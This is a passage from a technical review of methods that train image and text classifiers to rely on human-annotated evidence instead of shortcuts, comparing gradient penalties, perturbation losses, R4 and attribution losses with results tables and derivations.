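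The finding supports the idea that a network is right more often when it actually uses the evidence that people use. But it is a correlation, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody changed plausibility while holding everything else constant. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and plausible maps. The figures of 12.5% and 90% are also the ends of fitted curves, where there may be few actual predictions. The faithfulness tests replace regions of the picture, and the sufficiency term trains some of the networks to handle such changes, so their maps may score well partly because of that training.

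### Right-reason scores as predictors

If maps are unreliable, researchers could test a model's behaviour directly. Ying and colleagues proposed three scores for whether a model is right for the right reasons. Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it receives only the marked regions. Invariance is how often its answer stays the same when unmarked regions are added to the marked ones. Uncertainty is its average confidence when it receives only unmarked regions, and a lower score is better.

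VisFIS improved all three scores on CLEVR-XAI: sufficiency rose from 48.8 to 76.7, invariance from 77.9 to 91.7, and confidence without evidence fell from 55.2 to 43.6. These gains are unsurprising because the training terms closely resemble the scores. Training with changing random masks also brought sufficiency to 73.6 and invariance to 92.6, so a network can do well on these two without any annotations.

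Ying and colleagues then tested whether the scores, measured on familiar data, could predict out-of-distribution accuracy. They repeatedly fitted a statistical model to 90 networks and used it to predict the accuracy of 10 others.

| Information about the network | Correlation with accuracy under shift |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.33 |
| Invariance | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.02 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.86 |
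| Accuracy and all three scores | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.86 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.91 |

Ordinary accuracy predicted generalisation better than any of the scores, and combining the scores with accuracy did not improve the prediction. The results were similar on the other datasets and with LXMERT, apart from a slight improvement on GQA. Ying and colleagues still consider the scores reasonable goals for a model, but don't recommend using them to measure how well it will generalise.

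Ordinary accuracy may not always be such a good guide. These networks all learned from the same data and faced the same kind of shift, and those that did better on familiar questions also tended to do better on the others. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia rates more unequal between hospitals, the AUC rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Right-reason scores might be more useful in a case like that, where a shortcut improves results on familiar data, but the experiment on these networks did not test such a case.

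### Controls for later studies

A later study needs to compare correct annotations with random ones, using the same loss, the same examples and equally careful tuning. It should include both fixed and changing random masks. If the loss has several terms, each term needs a separate control.

The content of the guidance may well explain part of the gain. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*, steered UpDn's attention towards regions that a program had learned, without human marks, to match to phrases in the question. Accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Using random values instead raised it to 63.6%, and giving all regions the same value raised it to 63.7%, so about a third of the gain did not depend on which regions the method favoured.

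Annotations can also differ in ways other than content, such as length. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), a study of language models trained to write explanations along with their answers, includes a control with explanations shuffled between examples. It also cuts different kinds of explanation to the same length and finds that their content matters, not just their length. The equivalent for images would be to compare correct masks with masks of the same size and shape in the wrong place.

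The study should also include a regulariser that uses no annotations. It should include ordinary fine-tuning on only the annotated examples as well, to check whether those examples are unusual. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained network on both shifted and familiar data, with 8,000 VQA-CP training questions held out as the familiar data. Many researchers had retrained their model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, and this hid how much accuracy the VQA-CP version had lost on familiar questions. Teney and colleagues also advise reporting results on the harder questions separately, because guessing rarely gets them right.

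Finally, the test should be hard to pass without the evidence. Reich and Schultz built such a test from GQA questions whose answer is an object's name. They kept each question but edited the description the model receives of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, and changed the correct answer to match. Ordinary UpDn scored 40% on the original questions and 16% on the edited ones, and answered fewer than 4% of the edited questions correctly without relying on the relevant object. Training on corrected object descriptions, with no attribution loss, raised accuracy on the edited questions to 64%.

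## Why a correct map on the training data may not be enough, 2019 to 2025

Suppose a network's output depends on the value $t$ of a shortcut as follows:

$$f(t) = \sin^2(\pi t), \qquad f'(t) = \pi\sin(2\pi t)$$

If $t$ is 0 in half of the training images and 0.5 in the others, the slope is zero at every training image, and so is the 2017 gradient penalty. But the output rises from 0 to 1 between those two values, so the shortcut alone decides the prediction. The gradient map correctly shows the effect of a tiny change to each image, but it does not show what happens when one shortcut replaces the other. This may be what happened with the letters on Zhang and colleagues' knee X-rays.

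A network's attribution map can also change greatly while its predictions stay the same, as Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), among others, showed.

Training can change a model's saliency map more than it changes which inputs the model relies on. In one experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, the colour of a small square matched the class in 95% of the training pictures of clothing. A network trained with all four VisFIS terms became more accurate on pictures with random squares, and its maps highlighted the clothing more. But the maps became less faithful in a test that changes the highest-scored pixels first. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the network was still sensitive to things the new maps no longer highlighted.

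### A gradient that holds over a region

The gradient at one point describes the surrounding region only if it stays about the same there. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, measured how much it can vary. For a set $T$ of inputs around an example, the fragility of the gradient for input $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x'\in T}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}(x') - \min_{x'\in T}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}(x')$$

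where $\ell$ is the loss or class score that the map explains. For the sine function, with $T$ running from 0 to 0.5, the slope ranges from 0 to 3.14, although it is zero at both ends.

Finding the exact maximum in a deep network takes too long, so Wicker and colleagues calculate with ranges. If an input lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6. Carrying such ranges forward through the network and back gives limits that the gradient can't exceed anywhere in $T$. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Adding the width of these ranges to the training loss makes the network nearly linear around each example.

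The stability reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the radius of $T$ in training. It fell by 5% on a set of small skin images and by 3% on chest X-rays.

A saliency map can be stable even when the model relies on a shortcut. The function $f = 3t$ depends entirely on the shortcut $t$, but its slope is the same everywhere, so its fragility is zero. The loss has no relevance mask, so it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from real evidence. Training with this loss may still help someone find a shortcut. When Wicker and colleagues biased the labels in financial data, the gradients of networks trained this way revealed the use of a sensitive feature more readily.

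### Training on altered irrelevant inputs

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, used masks but no map. Their loss requires the network to give the right answer even when the irrelevant inputs change:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+(1-m)\odot\epsilon),\,y\big)$$

Each irrelevant pixel may change by up to $\kappa$, and the second term is the highest loss that any combination of these changes can produce. In the sine example, with a $\kappa$ of 0.5, an image could be moved from $t = 0$ to $t = 0.5$ during training while keeping its label, which would expose the shortcut.

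Heo and colleagues compared three ways of estimating this maximum. The averaged version replaces it with the mean loss over random noise in the irrelevant region. The worst-case version searches for a harmful change by taking seven steps, each in the direction that increases the loss, but it can miss the worst change. The interval version uses ranges, as Wicker and colleagues did, and compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others.

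The interval version never underestimates the danger, but it can exaggerate it. Suppose the correct class scores $2 + 0.5t$ and a wrong class scores $1 + 0.8t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The correct class always wins by at least 0.7. But the interval loss compares the correct class's lowest score, 1.5, with the wrong class's highest, 1.8, and so treats the example as a mistake, even though no single value of $t$ produces both scores. The method scales poorly to large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

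### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty works across a region only if the model is very smooth. They analyse a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits curves to data and has a length scale $\theta$ for how quickly the curve can change. Take a single training example at $t = 0$ with an output of 1, and require a slope of zero there. The fitted curve is

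$$f(t) = e^{-t^2/(2\theta^2)}$$

Moving the shortcut to $t = 1$ lowers the output to 0.61 when $\theta = 1$, but only to 0.995 when $\theta = 10$. The zero slope is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the smoothness.

Their general result has one relevant input $x_1$ and one shortcut $x_2$. If $r$ is the average value of $1/\theta^2$, moving the shortcut by $\delta$ changes the output by

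$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2) \ \ge\ 2\delta r\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". To make this small, $r$ must be small, so the length scale must be large. The result is better read as an indication than as a strict lower bound, because the proof uses approximations and hides constants that depend on the data. If every label were zero, for instance, the fitted function would be zero everywhere at any length scale.

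For training on altered inputs they derive an upper bound:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big| \ \le\ 2\,C\,r\,d_{\max}f_{\max}$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from a possible input to a training example, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The factor $C$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from a possible input to an input on which the trained model has a low loss. Effective training on altered inputs makes $C$ small, so the model can ignore the shortcut without becoming smoother.

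A neural network has no equivalent of the separate length scale that a Gaussian process could have for the shortcut. The usual tool is weight decay, which also smooths the response to real evidence. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds that standard penalties on the size of the weights often suppress causal features along with the shortcuts.

Heo and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small network that classified points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and the interval loss made it nearly vertical without weight decay.

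### Many irrelevant inputs at once

Altering inputs works less well when many of them contain the same shortcut. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to the label, and one relevant input that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. The averaged loss, with added noise of variance 1, leads to the weights

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

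With $K = 10$, the shortcut gets 9% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant input and 90% when there are 90. Independent noise on 90 pixels mostly cancels out when the model adds the pixels up, so their sum is still a reliable clue.

The proof applies only to the averaged version. A worst-case change would push all the pixels in the same direction, so the changes would not cancel out. Heo and colleagues expect the other versions to weaken too, because the worst change is hard to find or bound when there are many pixels.

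Their experiments included a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a digit filled one half of the picture, chosen at random, and a decoy whose colour revealed the class filled the other. The table also gives results for the sugar beet leaves of Schramowski and colleagues, with the background replaced by its average value, and for the skin lesions with coloured patches. The figures are accuracy in per cent for the worst class or, for the lesions, the worst combination of class and patch, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the training time on the lesions as a multiple of ordinary training.

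| Training | Digits and decoys | Leaves | Lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Averaged | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| Worst-case | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| Interval | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| Worst-case and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Interval and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

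The combinations nearly solved the digit task, where each method alone had failed. Heo and colleagues explain this with the gradients on the training images. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was tiny (0.0023), but it was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had shrunk both. With the interval loss alone, the decoy's gradient was only 5% of the digit's, but its absolute size was 6.7. Combining the two methods made both the ratio and the absolute size small. Of the two methods used alone, the interval loss had the better ratio but was no more accurate, averaging 68.1% compared with 72.5% for the gradient penalty, so the map on the training data was again a poor guide to accuracy.

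The settings for the digits came from validation images with an altered shortcut, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. On the real photographs, the combinations added little to the best single method. The lesion results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the gradient penalty and 4.3 for the worst-case loss.

### The largest gradient in a neighbourhood

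Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to the gradient but looked for its largest value near each training example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The attribution loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\Big\|(1-m)\odot\nabla_x f\big(x+(1-m)\odot\xi\big)\Big\|_2$$

In the sine example, a radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 around $t = 0$ includes a slope of 1.85, and a radius of 0.25 includes the maximum slope of 3.14, so the penalty that was zero at the training images is now large.

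Like Heo and colleagues, Ghitu and colleagues estimate the maximum in different ways. The sampled version tries random changes to the irrelevant inputs and keeps the largest result, while the adversarial version searches step by step. Both can miss the maximum, so they give a lower bound. The certified version uses ranges and gives an upper bound. According to the later, published text of *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the sampled version needs one forward and backward pass per sample, the adversarial version needs two per search step, and the certified version needs two in total. The certified version therefore needs the least computation, but they did not run it on the two largest networks, ResNet-18 and BERT, because the ranges don't scale well to networks of that size.

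The formulas for the three versions don't quite match the loss, because they measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training example, while the loss measures how large the gradient becomes. For $f = 3t$ the gradient is constant, so a penalty on change alone would miss the shortcut. The sampled version for text, however, uses the gradients themselves.

Two of the six datasets had coloured or grey squares in the corners of digits and skin images. In a third, every positive film review in the training data began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while the test reviews contained one of the two words at random. The table gives the accuracy of the worst group in per cent.

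| Training | Digits, squares | Skin images, squares | Film reviews | Lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Interval and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

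The certified version was clearly best on the digits. It beat the older combination by about 6 points on the leaves and by 0.6 points on the lesions, where the standard deviation was 9.2. The sampled version did best on the lesions but was unreliable on the leaves, where its standard deviation was 29 points. No version was best on all three datasets, so the choice of approximation mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

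Ghitu and colleagues also tested whether a steadier map would be enough by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each input and penalising that average. Worst-group accuracy stayed within four points of that achieved with the ordinary gradient penalty on all five datasets in the table. Unlike taking the maximum, averaging can hide a steep slope near the input.

The sixth dataset was Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which people have marked the relevant and the misleading regions. The score compares a network's accuracy when noise covers the misleading region with its accuracy when noise covers the relevant one, and the best possible score is 100. Ordinary training scored 48.5, the gradient penalty 51.6 and adversarial R4 68.5. Adversarial R4 also matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 99.1%.

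### What a bounded gradient guarantees

Suppose training succeeds and the gradient on the irrelevant inputs never exceeds $\delta$ within the neighbourhood. Ghitu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, to derive a limit on how much the output can change:

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le \delta\varepsilon\big(1+\tfrac12\varepsilon\big)$$

The second part of this bound comes from the second derivative. The proof assumes that if the gradient is at most $\delta$, the second derivative is too. That is false. The slope of

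$$g(t) = 0.0001\,\sin(1000\,t)$$

is never larger than 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 100. A function can wiggle quickly as long as the wiggles are small.

The conclusion survives, because the second derivative isn't needed. By the mean value theorem, the change between two points equals the gradient at some point $x^*$ on the line between them, multiplied by the distance along that line:

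$$f(x')-f(x) = \nabla f(x^*)\cdot(x'-x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad |f(x')-f(x)| \le \delta\,\|x'-x\| \le \delta\varepsilon$$

Only the irrelevant inputs change along the line, so only their part of the gradient matters, and the whole line lies inside the neighbourhood. This bound is simpler and tighter than the original. For networks with kinks, where the gradient jumps, adding up the slopes along the line gives the same bound.

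The distance $\varepsilon$ here is measured over the whole image. If each of 10,000 background pixels may change by 0.1, the total distance can reach $0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$, and the guarantee is 100 times weaker than for a single pixel. R4 therefore still has difficulty with large irrelevant regions. Ghitu and colleagues argue that it works better on them than the interval loss, but their two bounds are not comparable because they use the same symbol for a change in output in one and for the size of a gradient in the other.

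They also expected R4 to leave the relevant inputs unsmoothed, and checked this with the fragility measure of Wicker and colleagues. On the digits with squares, certified training reduced fragility on the square to 2% of the fragility on the rest of the image, compared with 57% for the gradient penalty. On the leaf images, it reduced fragility from about 4,500 to 89 in the background, but also from about 4,700 to 98 on the leaf itself. The network had become smoother everywhere, which the method was supposed to avoid.

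### Better masks or more masks

Ghitu and colleagues then reduced the share of training images with masks. On the digits, the certified version was unaffected until no masks were left, while the gradient penalty and the interval loss got worse quickly.

Part of that contrast may come from the set-up, because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they left it unchanged, the worst-group accuracy of the methods that used weight decay hardly varied with the number of masks. They suspected that weight decay produced much of the benefit credited to the masks, or was at least necessary for it. That would fit the analysis of the Gaussian process.

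The certified version used no weight decay on the digits, so its collapse without masks is better evidence that the annotations mattered. However, adding or removing layers without retuning the settings made its accuracy drop quickly.

Errors in the masks lowered accuracy more than missing masks did. The most harmful error was enlarging the marked region so that it covered part of the real evidence, which the loss then suppressed. Shifting or misplacing the region also lowered accuracy, especially on the skin images, where the marked regions were large. Surprisingly, shrinking the region had little effect, even though the part of a square left unmarked reveals the class just as well.

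Ghitu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prioritize mask quality over quantity. This is reasonable for planted squares, where a network can learn nearly everything about the shortcut from a few examples. If shortcuts vary from picture to picture, a few perfect masks will probably miss many of them. On the skin images with squares, accuracy did fall somewhat for most methods as masks became scarcer.

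### Changes beyond the neighbourhood

All of these guarantees hold only within the neighbourhood. Suppose again that the shortcut is 0 or 0.5 in training and the radius is 0.1. A function that is 0 up to $t = 0.1$, rises smoothly, and is 1 from $t = 0.4$ has no slope in either neighbourhood. Its R4 penalty is therefore zero, but the shortcut still determines every prediction.

A larger radius closes the gap, but it makes the search harder and the ranges looser. Heo and colleagues combined the worst-case loss with a gradient penalty and varied the radius $\kappa$ on the digits with decoys. Accuracy for the worst class was 30.0% at $\kappa = 0.1$, 95.8% at 3 and 86.3% at 5.

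Their tests with larger changes show how the protection fades. They added increasingly strong noise to the background of the leaves and measured the accuracy for the worse of the two classes:

| Standard deviation of the noise (square root of the stated variance) | Task loss only | Gradient penalty | Worst-case and gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| 3.2 | 38.1% | 53.4% | 60.6% |
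| 5.5 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 50.8% |

With weak noise, the combination was barely better than the gradient penalty. With strong noise it was 16 points better, but accuracy had fallen to about half.

Heo and colleagues tested a larger change by removing the shortcut altogether. When they painted over the coloured patches beside benign lesions, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the worst-case loss, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with the interval loss. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but both networks evidently still used the patches.

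The neighbourhoods also surround only the training images. Within them, the background changes while the leaf or lesion stays the same, so there is no guarantee about the same background beside a new leaf. For text, Ghitu and colleagues could define the neighbourhood as swaps between words on a list of misleading words, including the swap from "spielberg" to "jonah" used in the test. Doing the same for an X-ray would mean replacing one hospital's token with another's, which requires knowing what the other tokens look like.

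## Comparing training losses on photographs, 2022 to 2026

In most of those experiments, the shortcut was a square or a word whose position the researchers knew exactly. An ordinary photograph usually has, at best, a rectangular box around each object, which also contains some background. Rao and colleagues compared four attribution losses under these conditions, using two large collections of photographs and several kinds of attribution map.

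### Four losses on the same map

Rao and colleagues first divide every map by its largest score. With $\hat a_i$ for the scaled score of pixel $i$, $\hat a_i^+$ for the scaled score with negative values set to zero, and $N$ for the number of pixels, the losses are

$$L_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_i (1-m_i)\,\hat a_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\log \hat a_i^+$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|m_i-\hat a_i^+\big|, \qquad L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i a_i^+}{\sum_i a_i^+}$$

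RRR* extends the 2017 gradient penalty to any attribution map. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) raises the scores inside the mask. The $L_1$ loss lowers scores outside the mask and raises those inside until they are uniform. The Energy loss is the negative of the energy score, so minimizing it increases the share of importance inside the mask.

Suppose a model has two inputs, one relevant and one a shortcut, each with a score of 1. Training changes the scores to 2 and 0, and scaling then changes them to 1 and 0. The last column of the table describes a different picture, in which the box contains a bird with a score of 1 and a patch of sky with a score of 0.1. The only pixel outside the box has a score of 0.

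| Loss | Scores 1 and 1 | Scores 2 and 0 | Bird and sky in one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPCE | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| $L_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Energy share (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

PPCE sums over only the pixels inside the mask, so it is zero from the start even though half of the importance is on the shortcut. In the picture of the bird, RRR* and Energy require no further correction, while PPCE and $L_1$ still push the model to place importance on the sky.

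Because of the scaling, shrinking all the scores together no longer lowers RRR*, but raising only the relevant score does. If the relevant score rises from 1 to 4 while the shortcut's score stays at 1, RRR* drops from 1 to 0.06 and the energy share rises to 0.8, although the shortcut has as much influence as before. RRR* also penalizes negative scores outside the mask, because it squares every score there. Energy ignores them, so a network trained with it may still count a background as strong evidence against a class.

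### Better maps at some cost in accuracy

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014. They often show several kinds of object, and the network has to identify all of them. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The first was the ordinary network, with maps computed as input times gradient. The second had a modified design that gives exact integrated gradients in a single backward pass. The third was a B-cos network, whose design gives each pixel's contribution to the output. To save time, they used the map for only one randomly chosen class per image at each training step.

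Improving the maps usually lowered accuracy, so no single network was best. Rao and colleagues trained each combination with three values of $\lambda$ and kept every network that no other network beat on F1, energy and IoU together. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy and F1 on both datasets, and $L_1$ gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1 with few exceptions. PPCE barely changed the maps.

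The Energy loss directly optimizes the energy score, so it naturally does best on that measure. A fairer test used the exact object outlines available for some VOC images to measure how much of the importance inside a box fell on the object itself. The Energy loss also did better than $L_1$ on this test, as expected from the example of the bird and the sky.

The choice of network also mattered. With guidance at the input layer, the best B-cos network had 71.7% of its importance inside the boxes and an F1 of 79.4%. The ordinary network reached 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0%, and the one with exact integrated gradients reached 62.3% with an F1 of 68.9%. Rao and colleagues suspect that the other two networks' noisy input-level maps are hard to optimise. At the last layer, where maps are coarser, all three networks improved.

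Some networks improved in both energy and F1. With exact integrated gradients, one network gained 7.2 points in energy and 1.4 in F1. Accuracy still generally fell, as expected when shortcuts also work in the test photographs. For example, a network that ignores the people next to bicycles loses a useful clue that a bicycle is present.

### Few boxes, loose boxes and deeper layers

Boxes for only 25 VOC images (1% of the training data) raised energy by up to 23.0 points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. IoU rose by only 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Annotating 10% of the images gave results close to those from annotating all of them. Rao and colleagues increased $\lambda$ when boxes were scarce so that the attribution loss would keep its influence on training.

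They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. The maps from the Energy loss hardly changed, while those from $L_1$ became steadily worse because that loss pushes them to fill the whole box. This is evidence only about the maps. A looser box may also contain a shortcut, and the Energy loss would not stop the network from using it.

The same problem arises in medicine, where a box around a lesion includes healthy tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) warns that requiring the map to fill the box would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy regions. Its loss keeps only the Grad-CAM scores that are at least half of the maximum, and penalises the share of them outside the box. If an image shows several abnormalities, each class has its own mask. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, separately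 measure how much of the annotation a map covers and how much of the map lies inside the annotation. This distinguishes a map that fills the box from one that stays inside it without filling it.

Guiding a map at the input requires a backward pass through the whole network, so Rao and colleagues instead applied the loss at intermediate layers of the B-cos network, while still measuring the map at the input. Applying it at one of these layers improved localisation about as much as guiding at the input did, and made training 1.7 times as fast. The effect therefore spread between layers more than it had in Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier.

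### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues tested whether guidance changes what a network relies on, using Waterbirds-100, another set of birds pasted onto landscapes. The landscape always matches the bird in the training images, but half the birds of each kind are on the other background in the test images. Only 1% of the training images had boxes. The researchers used images with matching backgrounds to decide when to stop training, so that decision used no information about the test. The table gives accuracy on the two mismatched groups, without guidance and with the Energy loss.

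| Network and guided layer | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 43.4% → 56.1% | 37.2% → 40.4% |
| B-cos, last layer | 43.4% → 53.1% | 37.2% → 41.0% |
| Exact integrated gradients, input | 38.6% → 49.2% | 39.8% → 47.0% |
| Exact integrated gradients, last layer | 38.6% → 54.2% | 39.8% → 42.5% |
| Ordinary, input | 53.7% → 47.9% | 39.6% → 42.4% |
| Ordinary, last layer | 53.7% → 60.7% | 39.6% → 56.1% |

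The paper's headline result is a rise in "worst-group accuracy" from 43.4% to 56.1%. The paper always uses this term for accuracy on waterbirds on land, but the B-cos network did worse on landbirds on water both before and after guidance, so its true worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. The ordinary network did better when guided at the last layer, with at least 56% accuracy in both groups, but guidance at the input made it worse at recognising waterbirds on land. Results varied by several points between the four runs.

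Rao and colleagues then reversed the task. The network had to name the background, and the mask covered everything outside the box. Since bird and background always match in training, the labels are effectively the same as before and only the masks differ, so the experiment tests whether the content of the masks matters. For waterbirds on land, the guided B-cos network named the background correctly in 62.8% of images and answered according to the bird in the other 37.2%. The share of answers that matched the bird was 43.4% without guidance and 56.1% with masks on the bird. The masks therefore steered the network in both directions, which the maps used with HINT had failed to do.

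The ordinary network guided at the input fails this check, because it classified 47.9% of the waterbirds on land as waterbirds when the masks covered the bird and 47.6% when they covered the background. Even the successes are modest. The penalty on internal concepts from Fel, Kowal and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group above 93% on similar pictures, although they started from a much stronger pretrained network.

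### Penalising only the regions that support the prediction

The four losses cover whole areas of a map, inside the mask, outside it or both, including pixels that hardly affect the answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, instead look for a small set of regions that is enough to support the prediction, and penalise only those that lie off the mask. They cut the image into 50 regions and score a set $S$ by

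$$F(S) = p_y(x_S) + 1 - p_y(x_{\setminus S})$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without them. The search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that raises $F$ most. It stops after ten regions, or earlier if the chosen regions alone give the correct class a probability above 0.8.

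If $v_r$ is the region chosen in step $r$ and $S_r$ contains the first $r$ regions, the two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{dev}} = F(\{v_1\})\ \text{ if } v_1 \text{ is off the mask}, \qquad L_{\text{red}} = \sum_{r\ge 2,\ v_r \text{ off the mask}} \max\big(0,\ F(S_r)-F(S_{r-1})\big)$$

Suppose a network recognises a boat mainly by a patch of water. It gives "boat" a probability of 0.7 when shown only the patch and 0.6 when shown the picture without it, so $L_{\text{dev}}$ is 0.7 + (1 − 0.6) = 1.1. If training lowers the first probability to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.3. If the next region is sky and raises $F$ by another 0.2, $L_{\text{red}}$ adds 0.2, whereas a region on the boat would add nothing.

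$F$ contains only the network's outputs, so this training needs no gradient of a gradient. But the search for regions takes many forward passes, and Chen and colleagues apply the loss only at every tenth step and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75. The method trains the network on altered pictures, much as the sufficiency and uncertainty terms of VisFIS do, but it uses an attribution map to decide what to alter.

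They tested it on Saliency-Bench, a set of COCO photographs with object masks, and on ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with 919 classes and exact outlines. The networks were CLIP (pretrained on images with captions), a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-101. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the pointing game score, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. For the two transformers, CLIP and the ViT, the penalty that Schramowski and colleagues applied to Grad-CAM acts on a similar map called Grad-ECLIP.

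| Dataset and network | Fine-tuning | Input gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Chosen regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 / 45.7 | 62.5 / 47.0 | 61.7 / 46.7 | 65.4 / 47.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 41.0 | 58.1 / 50.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet | 41.2 / 45.3 | 55.7 / 54.7 | 55.4 / 55.0 | 55.9 / 56.0 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.6 / 76.3 | 79.1 / 76.3 | 79.8 / 82.3 |
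| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 / 87.0 | 79.2 / 90.0 | 70.1 / 91.0 | 79.4 / 87.7 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet | 70.3 / 86.3 | 71.0 / 90.0 | 72.7 / 92.0 | 73.1 / 88.3 |

The new loss had the highest accuracy in every row, though often by only a few tenths of a point. Its pointing score was not always the highest, even though Chen and colleagues computed that score with the same search for regions as in training.

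The ViT on ImageNet-S is the clearest example of why a network should not be judged by its map. The penalty on Grad-ECLIP raised the pointing score from 87% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. A loss that matched the same map to the mask had almost the same effect, with a pointing score of 91% and an accuracy of 71%.

Chen and colleagues repeated the pointing game on Saliency-Bench with attribution methods that their training had not used. These were RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the output, and either Grad-CAM or Grad-ECLIP. The new loss scored higher than fine-tuning in five of six cases. For the ResNet, scores rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM. The exception was CLIP with Grad-ECLIP, where the score fell from 33.5% to 32.9%. The new loss therefore changed more than the measure it optimised, but on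 this evidence so did the older penalties. With the ViT, the Grad-ECLIP penalty reached a higher RISE score (44%) than the new loss (42%), though the penalty's accuracy was six points lower.

### The same masks without an attribution loss

A network may improve because the masks give it extra information, whichever loss is used. Chen and colleagues therefore included two controls that use the same masks only to alter training images. One randomly replaces the background with a uniform colour, and the other pastes the object onto the background of another photograph.

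| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning | Background removed | Background swapped | Chosen regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
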